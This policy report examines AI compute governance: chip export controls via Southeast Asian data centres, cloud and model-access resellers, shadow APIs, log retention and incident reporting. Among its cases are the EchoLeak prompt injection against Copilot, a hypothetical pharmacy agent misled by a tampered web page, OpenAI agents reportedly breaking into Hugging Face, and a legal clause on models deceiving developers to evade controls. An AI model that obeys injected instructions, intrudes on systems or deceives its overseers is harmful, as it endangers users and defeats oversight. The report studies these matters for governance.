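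Avoiding scrutiny is the hardest motive to establish. Tan infers that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. The 60 hard drives could have been used to save time rather than to hide the transfer, since they held 80 terabytes, which would take about a week to send over a dedicated one-gigabit-per-second line and more than two months at a tenth of that speed. Tencent's third party could be a front or an ordinary reseller. Better evidence would be a customer who turned down a cheaper offer of the same chips because the provider was American, or who split a job among several providers for no technical reason.

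### What the host countries want

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government wants to keep that business while staying on good terms with the United States. In 2025, under American pressure, it imposed controls on the movement of US-made AI chips. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told data-centre operators to comply with the new US rule, but he also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" them.

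Malaysian law treats re-export and remote use differently. On 12 November 2026, reporters asked Johari about the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. He replied that he could not "see what law that we need to use" if the company bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But within a week, Malaysia was investigating the unit.

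The law that Johari's government is considering would make anyone planning a data centre declare its operator, location and number of chips. As described so far, it would not require a list of customers, so the same rules would have recorded Indosat's racks in Jakarta but not INF Tech. A separate bill, due to go to the Malaysian cabinet in 2027, deals with energy, water and benefits to the local economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). Malaysians notice these effects of a data centre, but not its foreign customers' training runs.

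In Indonesia, foreign tenants can help pay for a national project. Indosat and the technology company GoTo have launched a 70-billion-parameter model that can chat in the country's most widely used languages. *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’* (Lim, 2025) presents the model as an attempt at technological independence. Indosat's chief executive said that the company treats all foreign clients alike once they comply with regulations, and that INF Tech never has physical access to the chips (Fudzilla, 2025).

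Singapore's ministries say they do not condone companies that use the city to get around other countries' laws, and they want to secure "trusted access" to chips for legitimate firms. Garekar (2026) points out in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the American rule favours American cloud companies over local ones. Singapore has also complained that US investigators gave it little help with its inquiries into server sales, despite repeated requests.

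Japan, where Datasection is based, has lighter rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for private companies. Under that law, officials could ask Datasection who its customer was but could not fine it for declining to answer.

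Host governments could reasonably object that the United States is asking them to bear the cost of a policy they did not choose. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the US rule to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in the region (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Tan adds that costly checks might push the region's operators towards Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. Checks run by the host government would answer the objection about sovereignty, but only if that government wanted to know who the customers were.

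### Renting from American companies

Some analysts think the United States would learn more by letting Chinese companies rent computing power from American providers. In Tan's account of the argument, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Those companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, though they could. If a Chinese customer moves to an Indonesian provider, or to Huawei chips in China, American agencies lose that source of information.

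The argument depends more on who owns the chips than on where they are. Osawa and Holmes found that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers the use of Nvidia servers in data centres outside China (*Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*). A Google server in Singapore is outside the United States, but an American company holds its records.

So far, though, this mostly describes what the US government could find out. King knows of no cloud provider that reports its Chinese rentals to the government, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot know how Chinese companies use rented compute unless providers have to identify their customers. Chinese companies may avoid American clouds when they have something to hide, which would leave only the workloads they don't mind American agencies seeing. By allowing these rentals,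 the United States would also be supplying the compute that its export controls are meant to withhold.

The argument therefore supports allowing rentals with compulsory reporting more than it supports leaving them unregulated. The form of the reporting also matters, because intelligence agencies would probably keep what they collected secret. A hospital considering buying the resulting model, or an insurer asked to cover it, would then be no better informed.

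## Resold computing power and resold access to models

Tencent reportedly rented Datasection's chips through a third party. If the third party bought the capacity and sold it on under its own contract, it was a reseller. A reseller knows its supplier and its customer, and has a commercial reason to keep them apart, since they might otherwise deal with each other directly. An investigator who starts from the chips therefore has to question each company in turn to identify the user.

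### Four kinds of reseller

An authorised cloud reseller is typically a local IT firm that has an agreement with a large cloud company to sell its services. The firm handles billing and support, but the customer usually logs in to the cloud company's own platform.

A neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips), may lease a large block of GPUs from a bigger cloud company and divide it among its own customers. The bigger company can measure how heavily the chips are used but has no accounts for the people using them. The larger company can also be the reseller, as when Microsoft rents from neoclouds and sells to its own customers.

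A marketplace lists chips from many owners and matches them with customers. The marketplace has the customer's account details, while the owner of the machine that runs the job can observe what the chips are doing but may know the customer only by an order number.

The fourth kind of reseller sells access to a model that someone else runs. It receives requests through an application programming interface (API) and forwards them to the model's developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. The developer can read a request but sees it as coming from the reseller's account.

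Contracts vary, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Seller | Who signs with the user | Who knows the user's identity | Who can observe the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud reseller | The reseller, often on the cloud company's terms | The reseller, and the cloud company if their agreement requires it | The cloud company |
| GPU cloud with leased chips | The GPU cloud | The GPU cloud | The GPU cloud, and the bigger company in outline |
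| Marketplace | The marketplace | The marketplace | The owner of the machine |
| Reseller of model access | The reseller | The reseller, if it asks | The reseller and whoever runs the model |

### One purchase through three intermediaries

Suppose Tarn Diagnostics, the invented company in Lyon, wants 400 H100s for 30 days to train several versions of a model that reads medical scans. It goes to a local broker, which places the order on a marketplace. The marketplace gets some of the chips from a GPU cloud, which leases them from the owner of a data centre in Johor.

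The broker knows Tarn's name and what Tarn has said about the project, but it orders through its own account, so the marketplace never learns the name. The marketplace knows the size of the order but divides it among four suppliers, so the GPU cloud receives a request for only 100 chips. The GPU cloud can tell that those chips are busy all month in a way that looks like training. But it pays the data centre's owner a fixed rent for a much larger block, so the owner has no separate record of Tarn's job. The owner knows exactly where the chips are and how much electricity they use, but not how many customers used them.

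At 40 per cent utilisation, Tarn's order comes to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the European threshold. That is too little to concern a regulator on its own, but 25 such orders would reach the threshold. Tan warns that customers can hide the total size of a frontier training run by spreading it over several clusters. Slow connections between distant sites make this expensive, but none of the suppliers could rule it out from its own records.

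Information also gets lost before it reaches the customer. The marketplace may describe the chips' location only as "Asia-Pacific", and the broker may not pass on even that. Tarn would need to know the country if its scans came from French patients. If it hired a second broker as a backup, both brokers might depend on the same building in Johor.

### Beneficial owners and shell companies

A reseller that does identify its customer may still learn only a company's name, and not who ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a 2024 US proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone with substantial control of a customer or at least 25 per cent of its ownership, and would also have made American cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks.

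A shell company has a registration, a director and a bank account but little or no business of its own. It can pass an identity check without forging anything, because the check confirms that the company exists, its papers are genuine and the person signing has authority to sign. Finding out who provided the money is harder, because the answer may be in another country's company register or in an unregistered private agreement.

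US export rules for AI chips depend on a customer's ultimate parent company, so a provider may have to identify that company as well as any individual who is a beneficial owner. A subsidiary of a large listed company has an ultimate parent, but there may be no individual who owns a quarter of the shares and so counts as a beneficial owner. A start-up may have no parent company even though its founder, with 30 per cent of the shares, is a beneficial owner.

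Anthropic does not sell Claude, its AI model, to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported allegations that Ant Financial and ByteDance had gained access anyway, partly through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. An overseas subsidiary can be a real business with staff and customers, so a seller that checked only the subsidiary's local registration would have no reason to refuse it.

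A supplier that carefully checks a reseller, down to its beneficial owners, still learns nothing about the reseller's customers.

### Authorised and unauthorised access to models

Some companies openly resell access to models, including Microsoft and routing services such as OpenRouter, which let a customer use many developers' models through one account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as documented channels because they disclose where requests go. It defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access in regions the developer has closed off, relies on the seller's own credentials or credits, and does not disclose where requests go.

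Many unauthorised sellers use pooled accounts, which they control and several customers share. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian on the Chinese market for American models. The customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers, and some pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Sellers can charge so little partly because they divide one subscription among several people and collect free sign-up credits. Some also sell their customers' requests and the model's answers to Chinese AI developers, or charge for an expensive model while supplying a cheaper one. The trade is poorly hidden. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

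A strong model's answers are valuable because a developer can use them to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that the laboratories used commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

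Anthropic identified the laboratories by comparing technical data across accounts and, in some cases, with other companies' observations. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, so resale doesn't always hide the user from a developer with enough data and a reason to look. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and it has an interest in the conclusion, which it used to argue for export controls it already supported.

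In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that the alleged campaign had involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond, and the report does not mention resellers. Such use is hard to spot one account at a time because it averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not be unusual for a programmer.

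Unauthorised resale can also help criminals. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said that attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It did not say how many attackers used resellers. Closing the resellers could have little effect on the number of attacks, because attackers would still have the open models. It might help investigators more. If an attacker uses a reseller, the developer's records lead to the reseller's account, and closing that account may cut off hundreds of other customers.

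### Audits of resold models

Resale also creates a problem for customers, since a reseller can send their requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that such a substitution may be well-intentioned, for instance when a provider wants to run its service more efficiently. It still makes the results unreliable for anyone who depends on them, and the customer usually sees only the text of the answer.

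Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in the published code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed before the researchers wrote up their results. The researchers tested three popular services in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through each of the three.

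They also tested 24 of these services' models against "fingerprints", patterns of answers characteristic of a known model. Eleven failed the test and three more differed substantially from the official version. A failure is evidence that a different model was substituted, but does not establish that the seller meant to deceive.

In the same audit, scores for harmful answers were sometimes well below the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A researcher who tested a model through one of these services could therefore publish a safety result that actually came from a different model.

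Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models and a wider range of sellers. They chose 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, half of which charged less than the official price. For each model, they selected 25 questions that it could answer but cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the answers with those from the official service.

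Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if price made no difference, so the link with price is plausible but not firmly established. The worst reseller got 41 per cent of the Claude questions right, counting refusals as errors, while Anthropic's own service got all of them right.

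A reseller that passes may still be replacing some of its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution", as distinct from replacing every answer. Wu and colleagues simulated it by mixing answers from official and cheaper models. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra's, their test detected the dilution in only 4 per cent of the simulations. When Luna supplied half, the figure was 78 per cent. When either of two less closely related models supplied a quarter, the test detected the dilution every time.

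Another test, described in *KBF* (2026), detected all 155 substitutions its designers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. That is encouraging for detecting the complete replacement of a model, but a reseller can change what it supplies from one week to the next. When Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had changed from passing to failing or the reverse, though some of those changes may have been noise in the test.

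Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added hidden instructions to each request or counted tokens differently. Four resellers also returned instructions to run software tools when the researchers had switched tools off. The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 screened answers, but their requests were harmless and might not have triggered any. They could not test whether resellers kept copies of conversations, because copying leaves no trace in the answer.

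Neither audit gives a failure rate for the whole market. Zhang and colleagues tested only three services, and Wu and colleagues left out sellers that had no English website or accepted only cryptocurrency, which probably excluded much of the Chinese trade.

### Which duties could pass down the chain

Resale also meets ordinary needs. A university in a country where the big cloud companies have no office may need an invoice in local currency. A small firm may want eight chips for a weekend when the owner rents out only hundreds at a time, by the year. Marketplaces put idle chips to use, and a company that can lease capacity can compete with the hyperscalers without building a data centre. Zhang and colleagues do not treat researchers' use of shadow APIs as misconduct in itself, since many of them face high prices or live where the official service is unavailable. A ban on resale would hurt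 these buyers and strengthen the largest providers.

Record-keeping would be the easiest duty to pass on. Each reseller would identify its own customer, keep the record and produce it when an authority asked, without showing its customer list to a supplier that might poach the business. The weakness is that tracing a customer through several resellers could be slow. If the broker, the marketplace and the GPU cloud in Tarn's case each took ten days to answer, investigators would need a month to trace the chain from the data centre to Tarn, and longer if one of the three was abroad.

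Checks on beneficial owners cost more, so it would make sense to reserve them for large customers. Tan suggests something similar for cloud companies, with audits once a renter passes a certain amount of compute. In a chain of resellers, somebody would also have to add up each customer's orders across brokers. A marketplace could do this for its own sales but not for its competitors'.

A reseller of model access could attach a code to each customer's requests. The developer would not know the customer's name but could see that 10,000 requests came from one customer, and could suspend that customer without closing the reseller's whole account. A dishonest reseller could issue several codes to one customer, so developers would still need to look for patterns across codes. Ansari notes that customer checks designed for a few large training jobs are harder to apply to huge numbers of automated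 requests, and that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on privacy. A code would limit the intrusion if only the reseller could link it to a name.

Suppliers could also require resellers to tell customers which model they are using and which country the chips are in. Wu and colleagues describe proposals for developers to sign their models' answers cryptographically, which would let a customer confirm the model's name however many intermediaries there were. The signature would have to cover both the name and the answer, or a reseller could alter the answer.

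Some duties can't be passed on, because a broker with no access to the machines cannot tell training from inference, and a reseller of model access cannot repeat the developer's safety tests. None of these duties would bind a seller whom nobody can identify, and such sellers run most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppliers can only close those sellers' accounts, and Anthropic reports that new accounts soon replace the ones it bans.

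## Logs and data held where investigators cannot reach them

Even after investigators have identified every company in a chain of resellers, they have to find out what the AI system did. The company that could have recorded this may not have done so, or may have deleted the record. Encryption may prevent the company that stores the record from reading it, and a foreign law may forbid its release.

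### The records an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need to explain harm caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. It sorts the records into three groups, which different companies usually hold.

| Group | Examples | Usual holder |
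|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its answers and actions | The model's developer or host, and the company that runs the agent |
| System details | Model version, settings, training methods, recent changes | The developer, and the agent's supplier for its own software |
| Information about tools | Permissions, error messages, the contents of a shopping cart before and after a purchase | The agent's supplier, the tool's supplier or the user |

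The public facts about an incident are seldom enough to explain it. In 2025, for example, researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. Outsiders would have needed the activity logs to find out, and the records of Microsoft's changes to judge whether the fix was adequate. Even complete logs can mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

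### Missing and deleted logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties begin to apply in December 2027. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log for an agent's session, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says it prescribes no fields for tool use, changes to an agent's memory or tasks passed to another agent. A company could therefore keep its logs for six months and still have no record of why its agent paid the wrong supplier.

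Agents on private compute may leave even less evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, and found that it deletes runtime log files older than 24 hours. Its settings, saved memories and records of scheduled tasks survive in a hidden folder, so an investigator who obtains the machine a week later would still find those. But an attacker may have altered the logs before the investigator obtains them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite.

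When agents from several companies work together, each company may have a good log of its own part but no log of the whole interaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that whoever operates the software coordinating the agents should combine these logs. That is sensible where one company operates such software, but agents that simply meet on the internet have no coordinator to combine their logs.

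### Zero-retention contracts

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it. If OpenAI approves a customer for a zero-retention contract, it discards that customer's prompts and answers once it has processed each request. The main exception is images that may show child sexual abuse.

Customers have good reasons for not wanting logs kept, partly because a log that does not exist cannot be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated companies have strict rules on who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports, and that using another company to store data means notifying their own customers and changing contracts. The people with the most at stake may not decide how long the model's host keeps the data. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates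 the state's lawyers, points out that when a lawyer uses a product built on another company's model, the product's supplier makes that decision.

The objection is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An OpenAI manager quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic responded in June 2026 by keeping prompts and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days. It now offers eligible customers a temporary exemption, according to its *Covered Models*, and its older models are still available with zero retention.

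OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards a compromise in which the customer can store the records and the AI company's software scans them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version in which the company learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and its staff cannot read the conversation. Anthropic's version sends the alerts to the customer, and The Stack reported that customers will store the data under their own retention policies.

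Investigators must then seek evidence from many customers instead of a few AI companies. A bank whose passwords were stolen will probably be glad to hand over its logs, but a customer who is the suspect holds the logs and encryption keys and can delete both. The AI company may have an alert, but only if its software detected something. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of faults in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of the incidents. The figure is only suggestive for crimes, since the study covered operating faults, but a person's complaint may well come after the logs are gone.

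### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and the machine's owner could then read it. Confidential computing prevents this. The processor encrypts the memory a job uses or isolates it from the rest of the machine, and holds the keys itself. Before sending any data, the customer requests an attestation from the chip, which is a signed record of the software it has loaded. If the record matches what the customer expected, the customer releases the key to the data. The H100 was Nvidia's first AI chip to offer confidential computing.

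The method protects a hospital's patient notes from a cloud company's administrators. It also lets a developer run a valuable model in somebody else's data centre with less fear that the data centre's owner will copy it. The data centre's owner still has billing records and can measure electricity use and network traffic. But even under a court order, it cannot hand over prompts or answers it could never read. The protection is imperfect, since researchers have extracted keys by tapping the memory of machines they physically controlled.

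Confidential computing can still leave records for investigators if the customer runs a logging program inside the protected area. The attestation would later help to prove that the program was running. Someone has to require this logging before an incident, because the host cannot reconstruct the log afterwards.

### Which country's law reaches the data

In 2013, American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. The Act requires communications and cloud providers to preserve or disclose records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever those records are. With the appropriate warrant or order, American officials could demand logs that an American cloud company stores in Johor, but they couldn't read them if only the customer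 held the encryption key.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one government ask another to collect evidence for it. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* explains that a company may have other legal grounds for complying, but that the foreign order is not itself a ground. An American company with logs in Dublin could therefore face a valid US order and still need a separate legal ground under EU law to comply.

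Such a conflict can last more than a year, as a Canadian case shows. In April 2024, police in a national-security investigation obtained an order for account data linked to four internet addresses in France, Britain and Australia. The order named the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data. OVHcloud replied that a French "blocking statute" forbade it to comply outside the treaty process. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld the order because the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), written by a lawyer who handles such demands, argues that the court mistook the subsidiary's past helpfulness for control.

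By July 2026, 27 months after the order, Canada had charged both companies with disobeying it and obstructing justice. OVHcloud (2026) denies wrongdoing and says that French authorities had offered to process a treaty request within weeks. The delay did not necessarily cause the police to lose evidence, because OVHcloud had offered to preserve the data during the legal dispute.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China to give foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies any data stored in the country, personal or not, without official approval. If Indonesian police wanted safety-test results that INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up with rented chips in Jakarta, kept on a server in Shanghai, the company would need Beijing's approval before handing them over. Article 36 would not apply to logs stored only in Jakarta, though other Chinese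 rules might.

A data embassy holds data in one country under another country's control, by agreement between the two. Under a treaty signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in a Luxembourg data centre so that the state could keep working if an attack disabled its own computers. Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the Estonian area without permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would extend this to commercial data centres, where a foreign country's law could govern customers' data. Investigators in the host country would then have to ask that foreign country for logs held in their own. However, the host can give up only its own powers, so an American company operating the site would presumably remain subject to the CLOUD Act.

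### A wrong insulin order, day by day

Suppose a pharmacy in Ottawa uses an agent to reorder medicines. The agent's French supplier stores its activity logs in Lille and deletes each entry after 30 days. The model runs in Virginia under a zero-retention contract. The agent's memory, where it saves notes for later, is on the pharmacy's own computer.

| Day | Event | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a tampered web page and saves a false note that two strengths of insulin are interchangeable | The United States loses the prompt and answer almost at once |
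| 21 | Relying on the note, the agent orders the wrong strength | The United States loses this exchange too |
| 27 | A hospital admits the first patient | None |
| 31 | The Lille log for Day 1 expires | France loses the record of the web page |
| 33 | The pharmacy traces the error, resets the agent and calls the police | Canada loses the false note |
| 40 | The supplier refuses a Canadian order, and Canada sends France a treaty request | None |
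| 45 | The developer withdraws that version of the model | The United States loses the chance to rerun the incident on it |
| 51 | The Lille log for Day 21 expires | France loses the record of how the agent placed the order |
| 61 | A French court order reaches the supplier | Nothing is left to hand over |

Three weeks is an optimistic estimate for the treaty request. Geist (2026) describes a process "measured in months", in which Canadian police go through their own justice department, its foreign counterpart and a foreign court. The police still have the pharmacy's purchase records, which prove that the order was wrong, but they can no longer establish whether the web page, the agent's software or the model caused the error.

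The first loss in Lille came before anyone suspected the agent, because the 30 days started with the false note rather than the injury. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even six months may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

### Keeping evidence without exposing it

A six-month minimum retention period would have preserved both log entries in Lille. It would also have left about six times as much information about patients' medicines for a thief to steal. Removing names protects patients less than it seems to. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from disguised data. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period for ordinary use and a longer one where an agent can spend money or handle dangerous material. That seems better than one period for everything, but it requires companies to recognise risky uses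 in advance, and few would have considered a pharmacy's reordering software risky.

Preservation orders are less intrusive because they stop deletion without letting anyone read the data. Canada, France and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has a 24-hour network for requests to preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal paperwork follows. If the police had used the network on Day 33, they could have saved the log of the order, but not the log of the web page.

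Investigators cannot send such a request until they know who holds the data. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI took four more days to discover that the agents were its own. Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found none that fully settles what a company must preserve when it halts a system. A duty to freeze the logs as soon as a company suspects its own agent would at least have stopped the pharmacy from wiping the false note.

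Escrow would guard against customers deleting their own logs. An independent custodian would hold an encrypted copy, with the key divided so that neither the custodian nor the customer could open it alone, and a court could order both to cooperate. Companies would object that a programming agent's logs may contain an entire unreleased product, and that a custodian serving hundreds of companies would attract thieves. They could instead deposit a hash, a short code calculated from the log that changes if anyone alters it. A hash reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, but it cannot be used to recover a log that the customer has destroyed. For system details, Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators examine the model on the developer's premises, which would keep the trade secrets there.

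Access clauses in contracts can give a buyer the right to see logs, but they usually do not help the police or an injured patient, because neither signed the contract.

Cross-border agreements would have helped most with the delay. The Canadian law firm Osler describes an EU regulation on electronic evidence that lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce or preserve data, wherever it is stored. The usual deadline is ten days. If the pharmacy had been in Brussels, and the regulation had covered the offence and the supplier, the supplier would have had to respond to an order served on Day 40 by Day 50, a day before the second log expired. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let each side's authorities send orders directly to the other's providers. But all these arrangements are for criminal cases, so a health regulator who suspected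 no crime and only wanted to know whether other pharmacies' agents had read the same web page could not use them.

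## Incident reports and who has to make them

A health regulator that cannot demand a foreign company's logs could still learn about a wrong insulin order if someone had a duty to report it. Such duties exist, but they often fall on a company that does not know what happened, and the companies that do know may not report it.

### Incidents, near misses and serious incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that almost caused such harm. If a pharmacy's AI agent orders the wrong strength of insulin and a patient falls ill, that is an incident. The same mistake is a near miss if the pharmacist reads the label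 and sends the box back.

The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" to cover a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition and the OECD's both leave out near misses, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes them. They also found no agreement on whether a failure that recurs in many places counts as one incident or many, so totals from different collections are hard to compare.

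### The four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide a reporting duty into an addressee (the body that receives the report), a trigger (the event that makes a report compulsory), a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can enforce a duty that lacks any of the four; without a deadline, for example, a company cannot be penalised for reporting late.

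Their study, published in August, covers places without a leading AI developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. It leaves out the United States and China. The researchers found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend incident reports, and 78 cases where they looked for such a provision and confirmed there was none. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI.

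Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. The study found no binding duty in force outside the EU that requires a model's developer to report a serious incident.

Some governments use existing reporting channels instead. South Korea's financial guidelines tell firms to report at once any AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, through the channel they already use for other incidents. This approach is quick to set up, and the supervisor already knows the firms. But Schwab and colleagues warn that an existing channel usually keeps its original rules for what must be reported. An AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may therefore not have to be reported to anyone.

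### The duties in Europe, California and New York

In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. In the table, this company is called the "supplier" to avoid confusion with cloud providers.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some suppliers | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
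| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | The AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | The AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk |
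| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers covered by the Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as California's | 72 hours |

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Schwab and colleagues count the reporting duty for high-risk systems as in force, but it will have little practical effect until those rules apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty of developers to report incidents involving models with systemic risk. The Act sets no fixed deadline for those reports, and the deadlines in the voluntary Code bind only the companies that signed it.

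California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or loss of control over the model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

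Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed. This is a problem because a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never find out what the person did next. Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's approach, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

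They also criticise the EU and California for judging each incident separately. At the peak of a 2026 episode, users of xAI's Grok were producing about 6,700 sexualised images per hour of people who had not consented. A single image might not count as a serious incident, and neither law requires the company to assess the images together.

### A death after a misjudged emergency call

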